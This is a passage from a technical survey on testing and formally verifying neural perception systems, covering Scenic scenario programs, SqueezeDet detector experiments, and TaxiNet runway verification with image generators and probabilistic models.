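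Lines 4 and 5 place another car up to 5 metres to the left or right of the viewing car and 10 to 25 metres ahead. Suppose the program draws 3.1 metres to the left and 17 metres ahead. Where people drive on the right, that position is probably in the oncoming lane. The program sets no heading, so the car points in its lane's direction of travel, which in the oncoming lane is towards the camera.

Line 6 is a hard constraint, which every scene must satisfy. This scene does, because the cars are 17.3 metres apart. Line 7 is a soft constraint, meant to hold in at least half of the scenes. It holds when the viewing car is inside the other car's 30-degree field of view, which is a way to specify oncoming traffic. In this scene, the viewing car is inside that field of view by about 5 degrees. Scenic also enforces three rules that the programmer doesn't have to write: every car must fit on the road,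 no two cars may overlap, and the viewing car must have every other car in view.

Scenic handles a soft constraint by tossing a weighted coin and enforcing the constraint only if the coin comes up heads. Fremont and colleagues write that this makes the condition hold with at least the stated probability, but that depends on whether Scenic tosses again after a failed attempt. Suppose the coin is fair, the constraint requires an oncoming car, and only 10% of otherwise valid draws have one. If Scenic tosses once and keeps the result until it finds a valid scene, 55% of the scenes have an oncoming car, because all of the heads scenes do and so do a tenth of the tails scenes. If it tosses again at every attempt, then out of 100 otherwise valid draws it keeps 5 of the 50 heads and all 50 tails, and only 10 of these 55 scenes (18%) have an oncoming car. The paper's formal definition discards the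 coin toss along with the failed run, so it gives 18%. An author who needs a guaranteed share should check it by counting the finished scenes.

### Rejecting scenes and pruning the map

When a scene breaks a constraint, Scenic discards it and starts again from line 1. A car 4.6 metres to the right and 23 metres ahead would be too far away to satisfy line 6, and probably on the pavement as well. This method, called rejection sampling, keeps the valid scenes in the proportions that the program gives them. But it can take many attempts, and it never finishes if no valid scene exists. Fremont and colleagues report that all the reasonable programs they tried needed several hundred attempts at most, which took a few seconds.

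Some failures are predictable, so Scenic first prunes the map by removing places where no valid scene could be. A car 2 metres wide on a 7-metre road must have its centre at least 1 metre from each edge, so Scenic draws centres only from the middle 5 metres. This avoids 29% of the draws and loses no valid scene. If a program requires two cars to face each other within 30 metres, Scenic drops every stretch of road with no oncoming stretch that close. For several lanes of dense traffic, it keeps a narrow road only where another road is near enough to hold some of the cars. The 2020 version adds a test for moving scenes. For example, a car that must reach a junction within 10 seconds, at no more than 15 metres per second, has to start within 150 metres of it. Pruning could cut the number of attempts to a third or less.

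Other tools use a solver to calculate a scene that satisfies all the constraints. *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026) contrasts this approach with Scenic's. A solver should do better when valid scenes are very rare, but its solutions don't necessarily follow the program's probabilities, and a statistical guarantee requires scenes that do.

Rejection also shifts probabilities the programmer never thought about. Line 3 spreads the viewing cars evenly over the roads, but rejection discards more second cars on narrow, winding lanes than on wide avenues, so avenues are overrepresented in the finished scenes.

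### Testing and retraining a car detector

For their main experiments, Fremont and colleagues connected Scenic to the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They used 13 of the game's car models with equal probability, gave the cars colours in the proportions found on real roads, and could set the time of day and choose among 14 kinds of weather. The network was SqueezeDet, which draws a box around each car it finds in a road image. A box is correct if its overlap with the car's true box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. Precision is the share of the network's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the cars it finds.

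Fremont and colleagues trained the SqueezeDet network on 4,000 images, 1,000 each from programs that place one, two, three or four cars within 10 degrees of the road's direction. On 200 new images from the same programs, precision was 83.1% and recall 92.6%. When they fixed the conditions to sunshine at noon, precision was 85.7% and recall 94.3%. In rain at midnight, precision was 72.8% and recall 92.8%. The network found nearly as many cars on rainy nights but drew many more boxes that matched no car. They suspect the training images included too few rainy nights, since their default settings make rain less likely than sunshine.

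Next, they tried to improve a network by adding difficult scenes. A program of about seven lines places one car partly behind another, as seen from the camera. The main training set came from other researchers, who had let the game's own drivers wander around while taking screenshots. Fremont and colleagues trained SqueezeDet on 5,000 of these screenshots, then replaced 250 of them with overlapping cars and trained it again, eight times with different replacements. They also ran a cleaner comparison, in which the ordinary images came from Scenic's own two-car program. The table shows the averages and their spread, in percent:

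| Training images | Precision, ordinary scenes | Recall, ordinary scenes | Precision, overlapping cars | Recall, overlapping cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots only | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 65.7 ± 4.0 |
| 5% overlapping | 73.1 ± 2.3 | 37.0 ± 1.6 | 68.9 ± 3.2 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |
| Two-car program only | 96.5 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 0.5 | 94.6 ± 1.1 | 82.1 ± 1.4 |
| 10% overlapping | 95.3 ± 2.1 | 96.2 ± 0.5 | 93.9 ± 2.5 | 86.9 ± 1.7 |
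| 20% overlapping | 96.5 ± 0.7 | 96.0 ± 0.6 | 96.2 ± 0.5 | 89.7 ± 1.4 |
| 30% overlapping | 96.5 ± 0.9 | 96.5 ± 0.6 | 96.0 ± 1.6 | 90.1 ± 1.8 |

With the screenshots, precision on overlapping cars rose by 6.1 points. If the ± figures are standard deviations, this gain is about two and a half times its standard error, while the gain in recall is within the noise. The added images came from the same program as the test images, so part of the gain could come from a familiar camera position or from always seeing exactly two cars. The two-car comparison largely avoids this problem because both sets come from similar programs. In that comparison, recall on overlapping cars rose by 8 points, and scores on ordinary scenes did not fall.

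### One car that the network saw as three

The last experiment begins with a single failure. SqueezeDet had drawn three boxes on an image of one car, seen from behind at a slight angle. Fremont and colleagues wrote programs that keep parts of this scene fixed and vary the rest, and generated 150 images from each:

| What varies | Precision |
|---|---|
| Car model and colour | 80.3% |
| Background | 50.5% |
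| Small changes in position and heading | 62.8% |
| Position, but close to the camera | 53.1% |
| Position, at the same apparent angle | 58.9% |
| Position and angle | 67.5% |
| Background, model and colour | 61.3% |
| Position, but close and at the same apparent angle | 52.4% |
| Model and position, but close | 58.6% |

Like a norm ball, each program defines a neighbourhood around one image. The network kept making the same kind of mistake when the whole scene was moved to another street, which changes nearly every pixel, but changing the car model or colour often removed the mistake. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the car model, the viewing angle and closeness to the camera all contribute. Some of the comparisons behind this conclusion are weak. The evidence for closeness rests partly on a difference between 58.9% and 52.4%, and with 150 images Hoeffding's inequality allows an error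 of 11 points in each figure.

Retraining gave the diagnosis some support. Replacing 400 of the 4,000 training images with images of close cars raised precision on ordinary scenes from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. Using images of close cars at a shallow angle instead raised precision only to 84.0%. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original failure lowered it to 78.7%, but this was a weak baseline because all 400 copies came from one image.

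### Rules that predict failures

Choosing the variations by hand takes time and good guesses. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, automated the search, again with SqueezeDet and the same game. Because a program generated every image, they had a list of its features: the time, the weather, and each car's model, colour, heading and distance. They recorded whether SqueezeDet's output for each image was correct, then used standard algorithms to look for short rules linking the features to that result.

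One algorithm builds a decision tree, which splits the scenes by one feature at a time. Another, called anchors, starts from a single scene and looks for conditions that nearly always lead to the same mark. Some runs also included information about which of the network's neurons were active. This helped the algorithms find rules for correct detections, but mostly not for failures.

They wrote four programs and generated 950 images from each to find rules and another 950 to test them. To check a rule for failures, they added it to the program as a constraint and generated 500 new images. The table compares how often the network was right or wrong in all scenes and in those that satisfy the best rule:

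| Scene | Correct: all scenes → with rule | Incorrect: all scenes → with rule |
|---|---|---|
| A car cuts across a traffic island | 65.3% → 89.4% | 34.7% → 87.2% |
| One car hides another at a T-junction | 72.3% → 82.3% | 27.7% → 44.9% |
| Three cars merge in front of a low sun | 61.7% → 79.4% | 38.3% → 83.4% |
| One car cuts in and another crosses the centre line | 89.6% → 96.2% | 10.4% → 57.3% |

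At the traffic island, the network did well when the other car was more than about 11 metres away. It usually failed when the car was within 8.84 metres and was a model called Pranger. Kim and colleagues call it counter-intuitive that near cars cause more failures than distant ones, but this agrees with an earlier finding by Fremont and colleagues.

A rule with a high failure rate may still cover few of the failures. With 14 equally likely models, a Pranger appears in about 7% of the traffic-island scenes, so the rule can cover at most 18% of the failures there. The best rule for the last program requires three particular models in three particular places, plus ranges for their colours. Even ignoring the colours, only one scene in 2,744 would match, and the rule would cover about 0.2% of the failures. Kim and colleagues put its coverage at 87.1% of the feature space, which can't be the share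 of scenes that match it.

The marks themselves also depend on a choice. Kim and colleagues combined precision p and recall r into one score per image and called the image correct if the score was above 0.8:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

In a scene with four cars, a network that finds three and draws no false boxes has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75, which gives an F1 score of 0.86. The image counts as correct even if the missed car is the one cutting in.

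### Failures in words, and labels from the scene

It is often hard to know what to do with a counterexample from a norm ball, other than train on it. Given a rule such as "the network draws false boxes on nearby cars," a developer can collect more images of nearby cars or have a second sensor check the network at short range. The developer can also put the rule back into the program, which then defines a smaller input region full of failures. Anyone can draw new images from that region to retrain the network or check whether a repair worked.

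As with the bars and the handwritten characters, each picture comes with its correct answer, so nobody has to draw boxes on thousands of images. But the scene can include objects that a person could not see in the picture. Scenic tests whether an object is visible using only its distance and angle from the viewer, and ignores anything in between. A car completely hidden behind a bus would therefore count as visible, and missing it would lower the network's recall. The program for overlapping cars avoids this by shifting the rear car at least 1.25 metres sideways.

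These results are statistical because they have to rely on sampling. The game's code is secret, so no verifier can calculate which pictures it could produce. The image tests also have no norm ball around each picture, so they measure only natural variation. Fremont and colleagues expect that properties could be proved for a program combined with the system it tests, and ScenicProver, a later tool, derives guarantees for whole systems in this way.

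### Scenic in 2026

SqueezeDet and the game are now old, so scores measured with them don't show how well current detectors perform. The language is still used, mainly to test whole driving systems in scenes that unfold over time. A program can now give each car a behaviour, such as following its lane until another car comes within 15 metres and then braking.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) combines Scenic programs with 19 driving objectives, from avoiding collisions with pedestrians to passenger comfort. The objectives are ordered by priority, so a driver that crosses a lane marking to avoid a cyclist scores better than one that stays in its lane and hits the cyclist. Scores based on this ordering matched people's preferences between pairs of drives 80.9% of the time.

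The benchmark has 200 programs for common situations and 27 for near-accidents. Chang and colleagues tested a planner with hand-written rules and a driving policy learned by trial and error. Their main score runs from 0, when a drive breaks no objective, to 1, when it breaks all of them. In common situations without pedestrians or cyclists, the planner scored 0.127 and the learned policy 0.134, which is about equal. In the near-accidents, the planner did much worse than the learned policy, scoring 0.470 against 0.252. The software that chose the speeds and distances used earlier results to pick values more likely to cause failures, so these scores are not failure rates under a fixed distribution.

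*VAST* (Ito and Azumi, 2026) connects Scenic to Autoware, an open-source driving system that has run on real vehicles. Ito and Azumi chose Scenic over the industry standard, OpenSCENARIO, because Scenic has probabilities and constraints built into its core. Writing Scenic programs has also become easier. *Chat2Scenic* (2026) and *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) both use language models to generate driving scenarios.

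### The author's choices

A Scenic program can produce only scenes that its author thought of and the simulator can draw. None of the programs for SqueezeDet includes an overturned car or a mattress in the road. Kim and colleagues used only uniform distributions and fixed the camera's position in each program, so their rules might not hold on other streets.

The simulator can also add things that the program did not specify. The game put pedestrians in front of the camera at random, and SqueezeDet often mistook them for cars. The list of features did not include pedestrians, and Kim and colleagues suspect that this combination is why one of their methods did poorly at the T-junction. Fremont and colleagues had to reconstruct the game's road map from an image, and errors in the reconstructed map put some cars on pavements. They removed those images by hand, so their actual input distribution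 depended on a person's judgement as well as the program.

ScenicRules relies less on the program author's imagination in two ways. For scenes with two other vehicles and a pedestrian, Chang and colleagues listed all 3,232 feasible combinations of manoeuvres and relative positions, then chose 100 such that every other combination differs from at least one of them in at most two of seven attributes. For the near-accidents, they gave a language model collision reports from the California Department of Motor Vehicles. It wrote each program in about 30 seconds, and most needed only minor corrections. The reports add events that an author might not have imagined, but only events that have already happened.

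The probabilities are harder to defend. Ito and Azumi tested the same driving system at a blind junction with two programs. The first started the other vehicle anywhere along its lane after a random delay. The second started it near the junction and set it moving as the test car approached. Dangerous encounters, in which the vehicles came within a few seconds of each other or of a collision, occurred in 10 of 25 runs with the first program and 20 of 25 with the second. The second program is clearly better for finding failures, but neither figure means much as an estimate of danger on the road, because nobody measured how often vehicles arrive in either way.

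Fremont and colleagues offer a partial answer by suggesting that an author can learn a distribution from data, such as the usual distance between two cars. An author can also report results for each condition separately. SqueezeDet's precision of 72.8% on rainy nights doesn't depend on how often it rains. If rainy nights made up 5% of the driving and sunny noons the rest, its precision averaged over both would be 85.1%, and at 30% it would be 81.8%. Readers can recalculate this average for a wetter country. Within each condition, however, the result still depends on how the program spreads the cars over the road.

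### From rendered roads to real ones

All the test images in the SqueezeDet experiments came from the game, so the scores don't show how well the detector works on photographs. Fremont and colleagues say that earlier researchers trained a detector only on images from the same game and found that it worked well on real ones. They add that rendered scenes can help find faults even in networks trained on photographs.

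Newer measurements still show a considerable simulation gap. In *NeuralSRender*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2026) used a trained video generator to make simulated drives look more realistic while keeping the layout of each scene. They trained detectors on either the raw or the treated images, then tested them on real road photographs from the nuImages collection. Average precision, a score that combines precision and recall, was 35.1 with the raw images and 40.6 with the treated ones. On the related task of labelling every pixel of real street photographs, the score rose from 32.4 to 40.8. Since the layouts were meant to stay the same, most of the gain probably comes from appearance, which a Scenic program leaves almost entirely to the simulator.

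Besides appearance, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) lists environmental conditions, sensor characteristics, cluttered backgrounds and scene composition as causes. A better program can improve the composition and the choice of weather, but it cannot reproduce how a real lens scatters light from oncoming headlights.

These studies train on rendered images and test on real ones. A robustness claim needs different evidence, that a network which passes or fails on a rendered scene does the same on the real scene. A network could fail in the game because the rain looks odd, or pass because the cars are too clean. The most direct check is to stage the scene and photograph it, which is possible when the scene is described in words, such as a large car parked 8 metres ahead. Fremont and colleagues mention that they tested Apollo, a self-driving system, both in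 a simulator and on a real test track, but the *Scenic* paper gives no results from the track.

Using a trained network to make the pictures more realistic can introduce errors. Lu and colleagues report that their generator could distort shapes and road markings when they trained it in one stage instead of two. If a generator moves a lane marking or reshapes a car, the label from the scene no longer matches the picture, and the network being tested may be marked wrong for a correct answer.

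## A runway camera: proofs over a trained image generator

A learned generator turns the description of a scene into a picture, as the driving game did for SqueezeDet. The generator is a neural network, unlike the game, so a verifier can bound its outputs as it does for a classifier. The best-studied use of this approach is on a network that steers a taxiing aircraft.

TaxiNet is an experimental system from Boeing. It receives pictures from a camera on the wing and estimates two numbers: the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway's centreline, p, and the angle between its heading and the runway, θ. A simple formula turns the estimates into a steering angle in degrees:

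$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat{p} - 0.44\,\hat{\theta}$$

If p is 5 metres and θ is 0, correct estimates give a steering angle of −3.7 degrees, which turns the aircraft back towards the centre.

TaxiNet has no classes, so a robustness claim cannot require the same label throughout a region. The general form of the claim still fits, because Q can be any condition on the output. Q can limit the error in the two estimates or restrict where the aircraft ends up. The second kind of condition allows harmless errors, such as a 1-metre error in the estimated position, which changes the steering by 0.74 degrees and hardly matters in the middle of a wide runway. The difficult part is defining P, the set of runway pictures, and it is equally difficult whether the network outputs labels or numbers.

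### Two networks joined into one

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a conditional generator. It takes p, θ and two latent variables and returns an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale picture, the size to which the system shrinks the camera's view. They trained it as a generative adversarial network on pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane. The latent variables account for other differences between pictures with the same p and θ, such as how far along the runway the aircraft is.

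The first generator had 2.76 million parameters. To make verification easier, Katz and colleagues trained a simpler network with 232,000 parameters to imitate it. The smaller network's pictures seem to be almost as accurate. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) later compared both networks' output with held-out simulator pictures using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. The large generator scored 0.855 and the small one 0.849.

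Joining the generator g to the perception network N gives a single network with four inputs:

$$(\hat{p}, \hat{\theta}) = N\big(g(p, \theta, z_1, z_2)\big)$$

The joined network is larger than N alone, but it is much easier to verify because it has fewer inputs. When a verifier's bounds are too loose, it can split the input region into smaller pieces and check each one. Halving every input's range gives 16 pieces for four inputs, but 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, for 128 pixels. Splitting this way is infeasible for a camera picture with thousands of pixels. Mangal and colleagues had the same problem with their generator's 100 latent variables.

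The four inputs also make the region easy to state, for example as "up to 10 metres from the centreline", whereas nobody can write down which combinations of 128 brightness values show a runway. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, add that many safety requirements concern the system's state. With the generator in place, both the input region and the conclusion of the claim are stated in metres and degrees.

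### From one second to the next

A safe taxi run depends on a sequence of images, because each steering command changes what the camera sees next. Katz and colleagues divided positions from −11 to 11 metres and headings from −30 to 30 degrees into a grid of 128 by 128 cells, each about 0.17 metres by 0.47 degrees. For each cell, a verifier bounds the steering angle over every state in the cell and every allowed value of the latent variables. The equations of motion then give a rectangle containing every state the aircraft could reach next, and the method marks every cell the rectangle touches.

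Suppose the verifier finds that the steering angle lies between −4.5 and −3.0 degrees for the cell with positions from 4.98 to 5.16 metres and headings from 0 to 0.47 degrees. The aircraft moves at 5 metres per second and the controller updates its steering once a second. One second later, the position is between 4.80 and 5.07 metres and the heading between −4.5 and −2.5 degrees. This rectangle touches 15 cells. The method repeats the calculation from each of them, and continues until no new cells appear.

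The starting region was every position within 10 metres of the centreline and every heading within 10 degrees, with both latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8. Katz and colleagues report guarantees that, for the pictures their generator can produce, the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre. The first guarantee can't apply to the whole starting region, because an aircraft at the edge, 10 metres out and pointing outwards, leaves the runway at once whatever the controller does.

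Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) repeated the second proof in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. With the original method, the set of reachable cells shrinks for 22 seconds and then stays at 661 cells, about 4% of the grid. The aircraft can't actually reach some of these cells. They are included because every rectangle has corners that the aircraft never reaches, and rounding outwards to whole cells adds more. Cai and colleagues reduced both errors by tracking how the steering depends on the exact state within a cell and by analysing two seconds at a time before rounding. Their final set has 240 cells, so the original was 175% larger.

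### Larger pictures

They also tried a camera-based braking system that must stop a car before it hits a stationary vehicle. Its colour pictures have 3,072 numbers each, 24 times as many as the runway pictures. In the version with smaller networks, a method that analysed one step at a time could not prove any cell safe, not even the cell for a nearly stationary car 60 metres from the obstacle.

Rounding explains this failure. Each cell is 0.6 metres long, and the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. A car moving at 0.3 metres per second covers at most 1.5 centimetres in that time, but the rounded set can grow by a whole cell, as if the car were approaching the obstacle at 12 metres per second. Analysing three steps at a time proved 2,669 of the 10,000 cells safe. Simulations found failures in 3,463, and the remaining 3,868 were undecided.

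Akinwande and colleagues have since determined whether each cell is safe for the same generator and controller, by also working backwards from collisions to the states that could lead to them. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464. The computation took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

VNN-COMP 2026 had two benchmarks, cGAN and LinearizeNN, in which the region is a set of ranges for a trained generator's inputs. The competition gives each tool at most six hours for a whole benchmark, so such problems have to be far smaller than the braking system. According to Ladner and colleagues, the winner, α,β-CROWN, entered every benchmark, while the tool ACT entered dist_shift, which distorts digits, but neither cGAN nor LinearizeNN. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that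 the tool CORA made the same choice a year earlier. The tool nnenum, from Bak's group, entered both. A good record on balls around photographs therefore doesn't guarantee that a verifier can handle a generator. Even α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2025, left the 3,868 braking cells undecided.

### A map of proofs in metres and degrees

Before Katz and colleagues asked where the aircraft would go, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) asked a simpler question about a car in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*: is the network's estimate of the distance to a lane marker always within 0.25 metres of the truth? Their generator takes only the true distance d and the car's angle to the line, and returns a 16-by-16-pixel picture. It has no latent variables, so each distance and angle together give exactly one picture. They trained it on 10,000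 pictures from a driving simulator.

They divided the two ranges into 400 cells and ran a verifier on each:

| Result | Cells | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 218 | 55% |
| Failure found | 56 | 14% |
| Undecided | 126 | 32% |

The result is a map that an engineer can read directly. Failures occurred close to the marker when the car pointed one way, and almost 3 metres from it when the car pointed the other way. Each counterexample is a position in which someone can place a real car, rather than a slightly altered photograph like those from a norm ball. The map took 208 hours to compute, even though both networks are tiny and the pictures show little more than a white line on black.

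In a second experiment, half of the training pictures had a gap in the line, and the generator had one latent variable to learn the gap's width. Serrano and colleagues had to restrict the training network that assigns values to this variable, because otherwise changing the variable also changed the car's apparent position. This matters for any generator with latent variables, because the correct answer comes from the position fed into the generator and no longer matches the picture if a latent variable moves the line.

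The verifier proved 37% of the cells in this experiment and found failures in 36%, although the tolerance was now 0.5 metres and the distances ranged only from 0.75 to 1 metre. If the tolerance and the distances are in the same units, a network that output 0.875 for every image would have passed every cell. A proof in this experiment therefore establishes very little, and the failures show a serious fault in the network.

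### Failures found in the flight simulator

A year before Katz and colleagues published their proof, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) looked for failures in the same task without an image generator. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, they wrote a Scenic program that varies the time of day, clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. X-Plane rendered the pictures while TaxiNet steered for 30 seconds. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres away, they allowed it 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres.

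TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1%. It consistently failed in the early morning, and it veered off where a crossing runway hides the markings. On clear afternoons its performance fluctuated because the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture, and the fluctuations disappeared when the team switched off shadows in the simulator. When they gave the controller the true position and heading instead of TaxiNet's estimates, every failure they retested disappeared, so the fault was in the perception network.

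Training a new network on pictures from the Scenic program raised the success rate to 82%. Adding pictures of the crossing to that training set and continuing to train the network lowered the rate to 73%. A network trained on a newly generated set, in which the crossing and the start of the runway appeared more often, reached 86%, with 0.5% of runs leaving the runway.

These failures don't contradict the proof, because Katz and colleagues verified a much smaller perception network, TinyTaxiNet, and required only that the aircraft stay within 10 metres. But in the simulator tests, conditions that weren't among the generator's inputs varied, and several of them determined whether the system worked.

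### Separate error rates for light and dark

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, treat lighting explicitly and do without generated pictures. They sort positions into five bands and headings into three, and run Boeing's full-size TaxiNet on a collection of labelled pictures. For each true state s and lighting condition e, they count how often the network returns each estimate y:

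$$\alpha_e(s)(y) = \frac{C_e(s,y)}{\sum_{y'} C_e(s,y')}$$

Here, C is the count. The network puts the heading in the correct band in 91.25% of the bright pictures but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft is centred and pointing straight ahead, the bright counts include 964 correct estimates and 44 that put the heading one band to the side. For the dark pictures, these counts are 499 and 621.

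With these frequencies, the whole system becomes a Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with a known probability. Watson and colleagues calculated the chance that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres or turns more than 35 degrees during two stretches of 20 steps. The table gives the worst case when the aircraft starts centred and straight with at least 90% probability:

| Lighting in the two stretches | Probability of error |
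|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row is for a single model built from all the pictures. That model would make the system look far too dangerous in daylight and far too safe in the dark.

When the order of light and dark is unknown, Watson and colleagues prove a bound of 1 − (1 − 0.306)<sup>k</sup> for k stretches, provided the start meets a condition they specify. The bound is correct, but at 52% for two stretches and 97% for ten, it is too high to be reassuring. They say that their high error probabilities come from a coarse model and deserve some scepticism.

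The method works for networks of any size, but it assumes that the network's errors depend only on the lighting and the current state. Real errors often persist from one step to the next. Suppose the network misreads the heading in half of the dark pictures. If each step were an independent draw, 20 misreadings in a row would happen about once in a million attempts. But if a shadow causes the misreading, 20 in a row could easily happen, because the shadow is still there at the next step.

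Katz and colleagues avoid this problem because a worst-case guarantee covers every sequence of latent values, whether the values persist or change at each step. The drawback is that the verifier must also consider scenes that flicker unrealistically.

### Missing pictures and false ones

The guarantee for the taxiing aircraft covers the worst case over the generator's pictures. Cai and colleagues say of their own work that safety with the generator doesn't guarantee safety in the real world. The generator's pictures can differ from the camera's in two ways, with very different consequences.

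The region may leave out some real pictures. Two latent variables can only reproduce variation that was in the training pictures, so if none of those contained a shadow, neither does the region, and a network that fails in every shadow could pass. It is hard to guess which omissions matter. Fremont and colleagues first included a tyre mark on the runway in their tests but removed it because its effect was negligible, while the shadow turned out to be a major cause of failure.

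Katz and colleagues did check for missing pictures by measuring recall, which indicates how much of the variation in the real pictures the generator covers. Recall can show that a generator has ignored part of its training data, for example by drawing every runway in the same shade of grey. But the "real" pictures here come from the simulator, and if they were all made under the same conditions, recall can be excellent even if the generator never draws a shadow. A more demanding check would calculate recall separately for pictures from early mornings, afternoons and runway crossings.

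The perception network's training data can also have the same gaps as the generator's. Serrano and colleagues trained both networks on the same pictures, so anything missing from those pictures was absent from both the perception network's training and its test.

The region may also include images that no camera would take. Katz and colleagues limited the latent variables to ±0.8 because more extreme values produced visible faults, but a verifier checks every combination within those limits, including any faulty ones that nobody has looked at. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that latent variables are harmful because they have no physical meaning, so researchers have to choose wide ranges for them and the verifier has to check many more images than the camera would produce.

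Like the 0.97 that means neither Yes nor No, extra unrealistic pictures can cause false alarms but can't make a proof wrong. The danger is that unrealistic pictures may replace real ones. If the generator draws only blurred runways, the proof doesn't cover sharp ones, and a network could handle the blurred runways but fail on the sharp ones.

The braking system's greyscale generator scored only 0.449 for structural similarity, and Akinwande and colleagues found that it gets the average brightness right but loses the structure of the scene. The complete result for all 10,000 cells is impressive as verification, but very weak evidence about pictures from the simulator's camera, let alone a real one.

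### Proposed remedies

Geng and colleagues remove the latent variables, so their generator produces one picture for each state. On four test systems, this made the verifier's bounds on the system's safety between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than with a conditional generator. They also train the generator so that the controller reacts to generated pictures as it does to real ones, even if the background is wrong. This approach is sensible if the real camera's pictures depend only on the state. On a runway they also depend on the sun, and a generator with no input for the sun can't represent a moving shadow.

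Akinwande and colleagues keep the latent variables but tie each one to a physical quantity, such as the amount of light, which they record when the simulator renders the picture. The region then has limits that an engineer can read and dispute. Their generators are also much smaller and score better:

| System | Earlier generator: parameters, similarity | New generator: parameters, similarity |
|---|---|---|
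| Taxiing | 232,000, 0.849 | 50,000, 0.867 |
| Braking, greyscale | 430,000, 0.449 | 30,000, 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | 3.86 million, 0.489 | 29,000, 0.823 |

The comparison somewhat favours the new generators, because their training directly rewarded structural similarity, while the earlier generators' adversarial training did not. But the new generators also had smaller pixel errors, and the gaps for the braking system are too large to dismiss. With the new colour generator, the verifier decided more than 80% of the cells in 550 hours, although the perception network was simpler than the original benchmark's.

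In this design, the state determines the shapes in the picture, and the latent variables only strengthen, weaken or shift whole layers of it. This helps keep the centreline in the right place when the light changes, but it probably also makes it hard to draw a shadow that moves during the afternoon. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they used only simulated pictures and that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera.

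Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, try to supply that connection with an assumption. Let h(s, ω) be the real camera's picture in state s and environment ω. They assume that the generator can always come within a distance ε of it:

$$\sup_{s,\omega}\; \inf_{z}\; \|h(s,\omega) - g(s,z)\| \le \varepsilon$$

The verifier then checks a norm ball of radius ε around every picture the generator can produce. If the assumption is true, these balls contain every real picture, and the proof applies to the real camera.

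To save computation, Ma and colleagues verify only a random sample of starting states and use Hoeffding's inequality to extend the result to the rest. If the verifier proves 950 of 1,000 sampled states safe, then at least 89.8% of all starting states are safe, with 99% confidence. The guarantee is statistical for the starting states and worst-case for the environment.

This handles slight blur and sensor noise well, because they change each pixel only a little. Shadows are harder to handle. If a shadow darkens part of the runway by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε limits the change in each pixel, a generator that doesn't produce shadows needs an ε of at least 0.4. As with the handwritten digits, a ball of that size may also contain pictures in which the centreline has almost vanished, and no network could pass. Engineers can test the assumption on the real pictures they have, but those may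 not include one that violates it.

One can also accept that the region is incomplete and watch for inputs outside it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, did this for an Audi network that suggests where a car should drive next. They recorded the range of each neuron in a late layer over the training pictures, and proved properties of the remaining layers for all values within those ranges. If a neuron's recorded values run from −0.1 to 0.6 and a new picture gives 0.8, a monitor warns that the proof doesn't apply. They could prove that when the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far left, but they couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight on.

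On a runway, such a monitor might catch a shadow that the generator never drew, but it would miss one that produces ordinary neuron values and a wrong position. Cheng and colleagues found that the late layers of their network had lost so much information about traffic in the next lane that a classifier trained on them could hardly tell whether there was any.

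## Blur, weather and style: changes learned from data

The runway generator draws a whole picture from a position and a heading. Other generators start from an existing photograph and change it, for example by adding fog. The input region then consists of every altered version of one photograph that the generator can produce. If x is the photograph, y its correct label, G the generator and z its latent variables, the claim is that all these versions get the right label:

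$$\forall z:\;\; \|z\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(G(x,z)) = y$$

This resembles a claim about a norm ball, where a radius δ limits the size of the change. But here δ limits the change in the latent variables instead of the pixels, so a small latent change can alter every pixel, as fog does. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* calls such a generator a model of natural variation.

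### Learning a change with and without matching pictures

The most direct way to train G is with pairs of pictures that differ only in the change of interest. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) used about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 different lightings, to train a conditional variational autoencoder, a version of the autoencoder that also takes the original picture as input.

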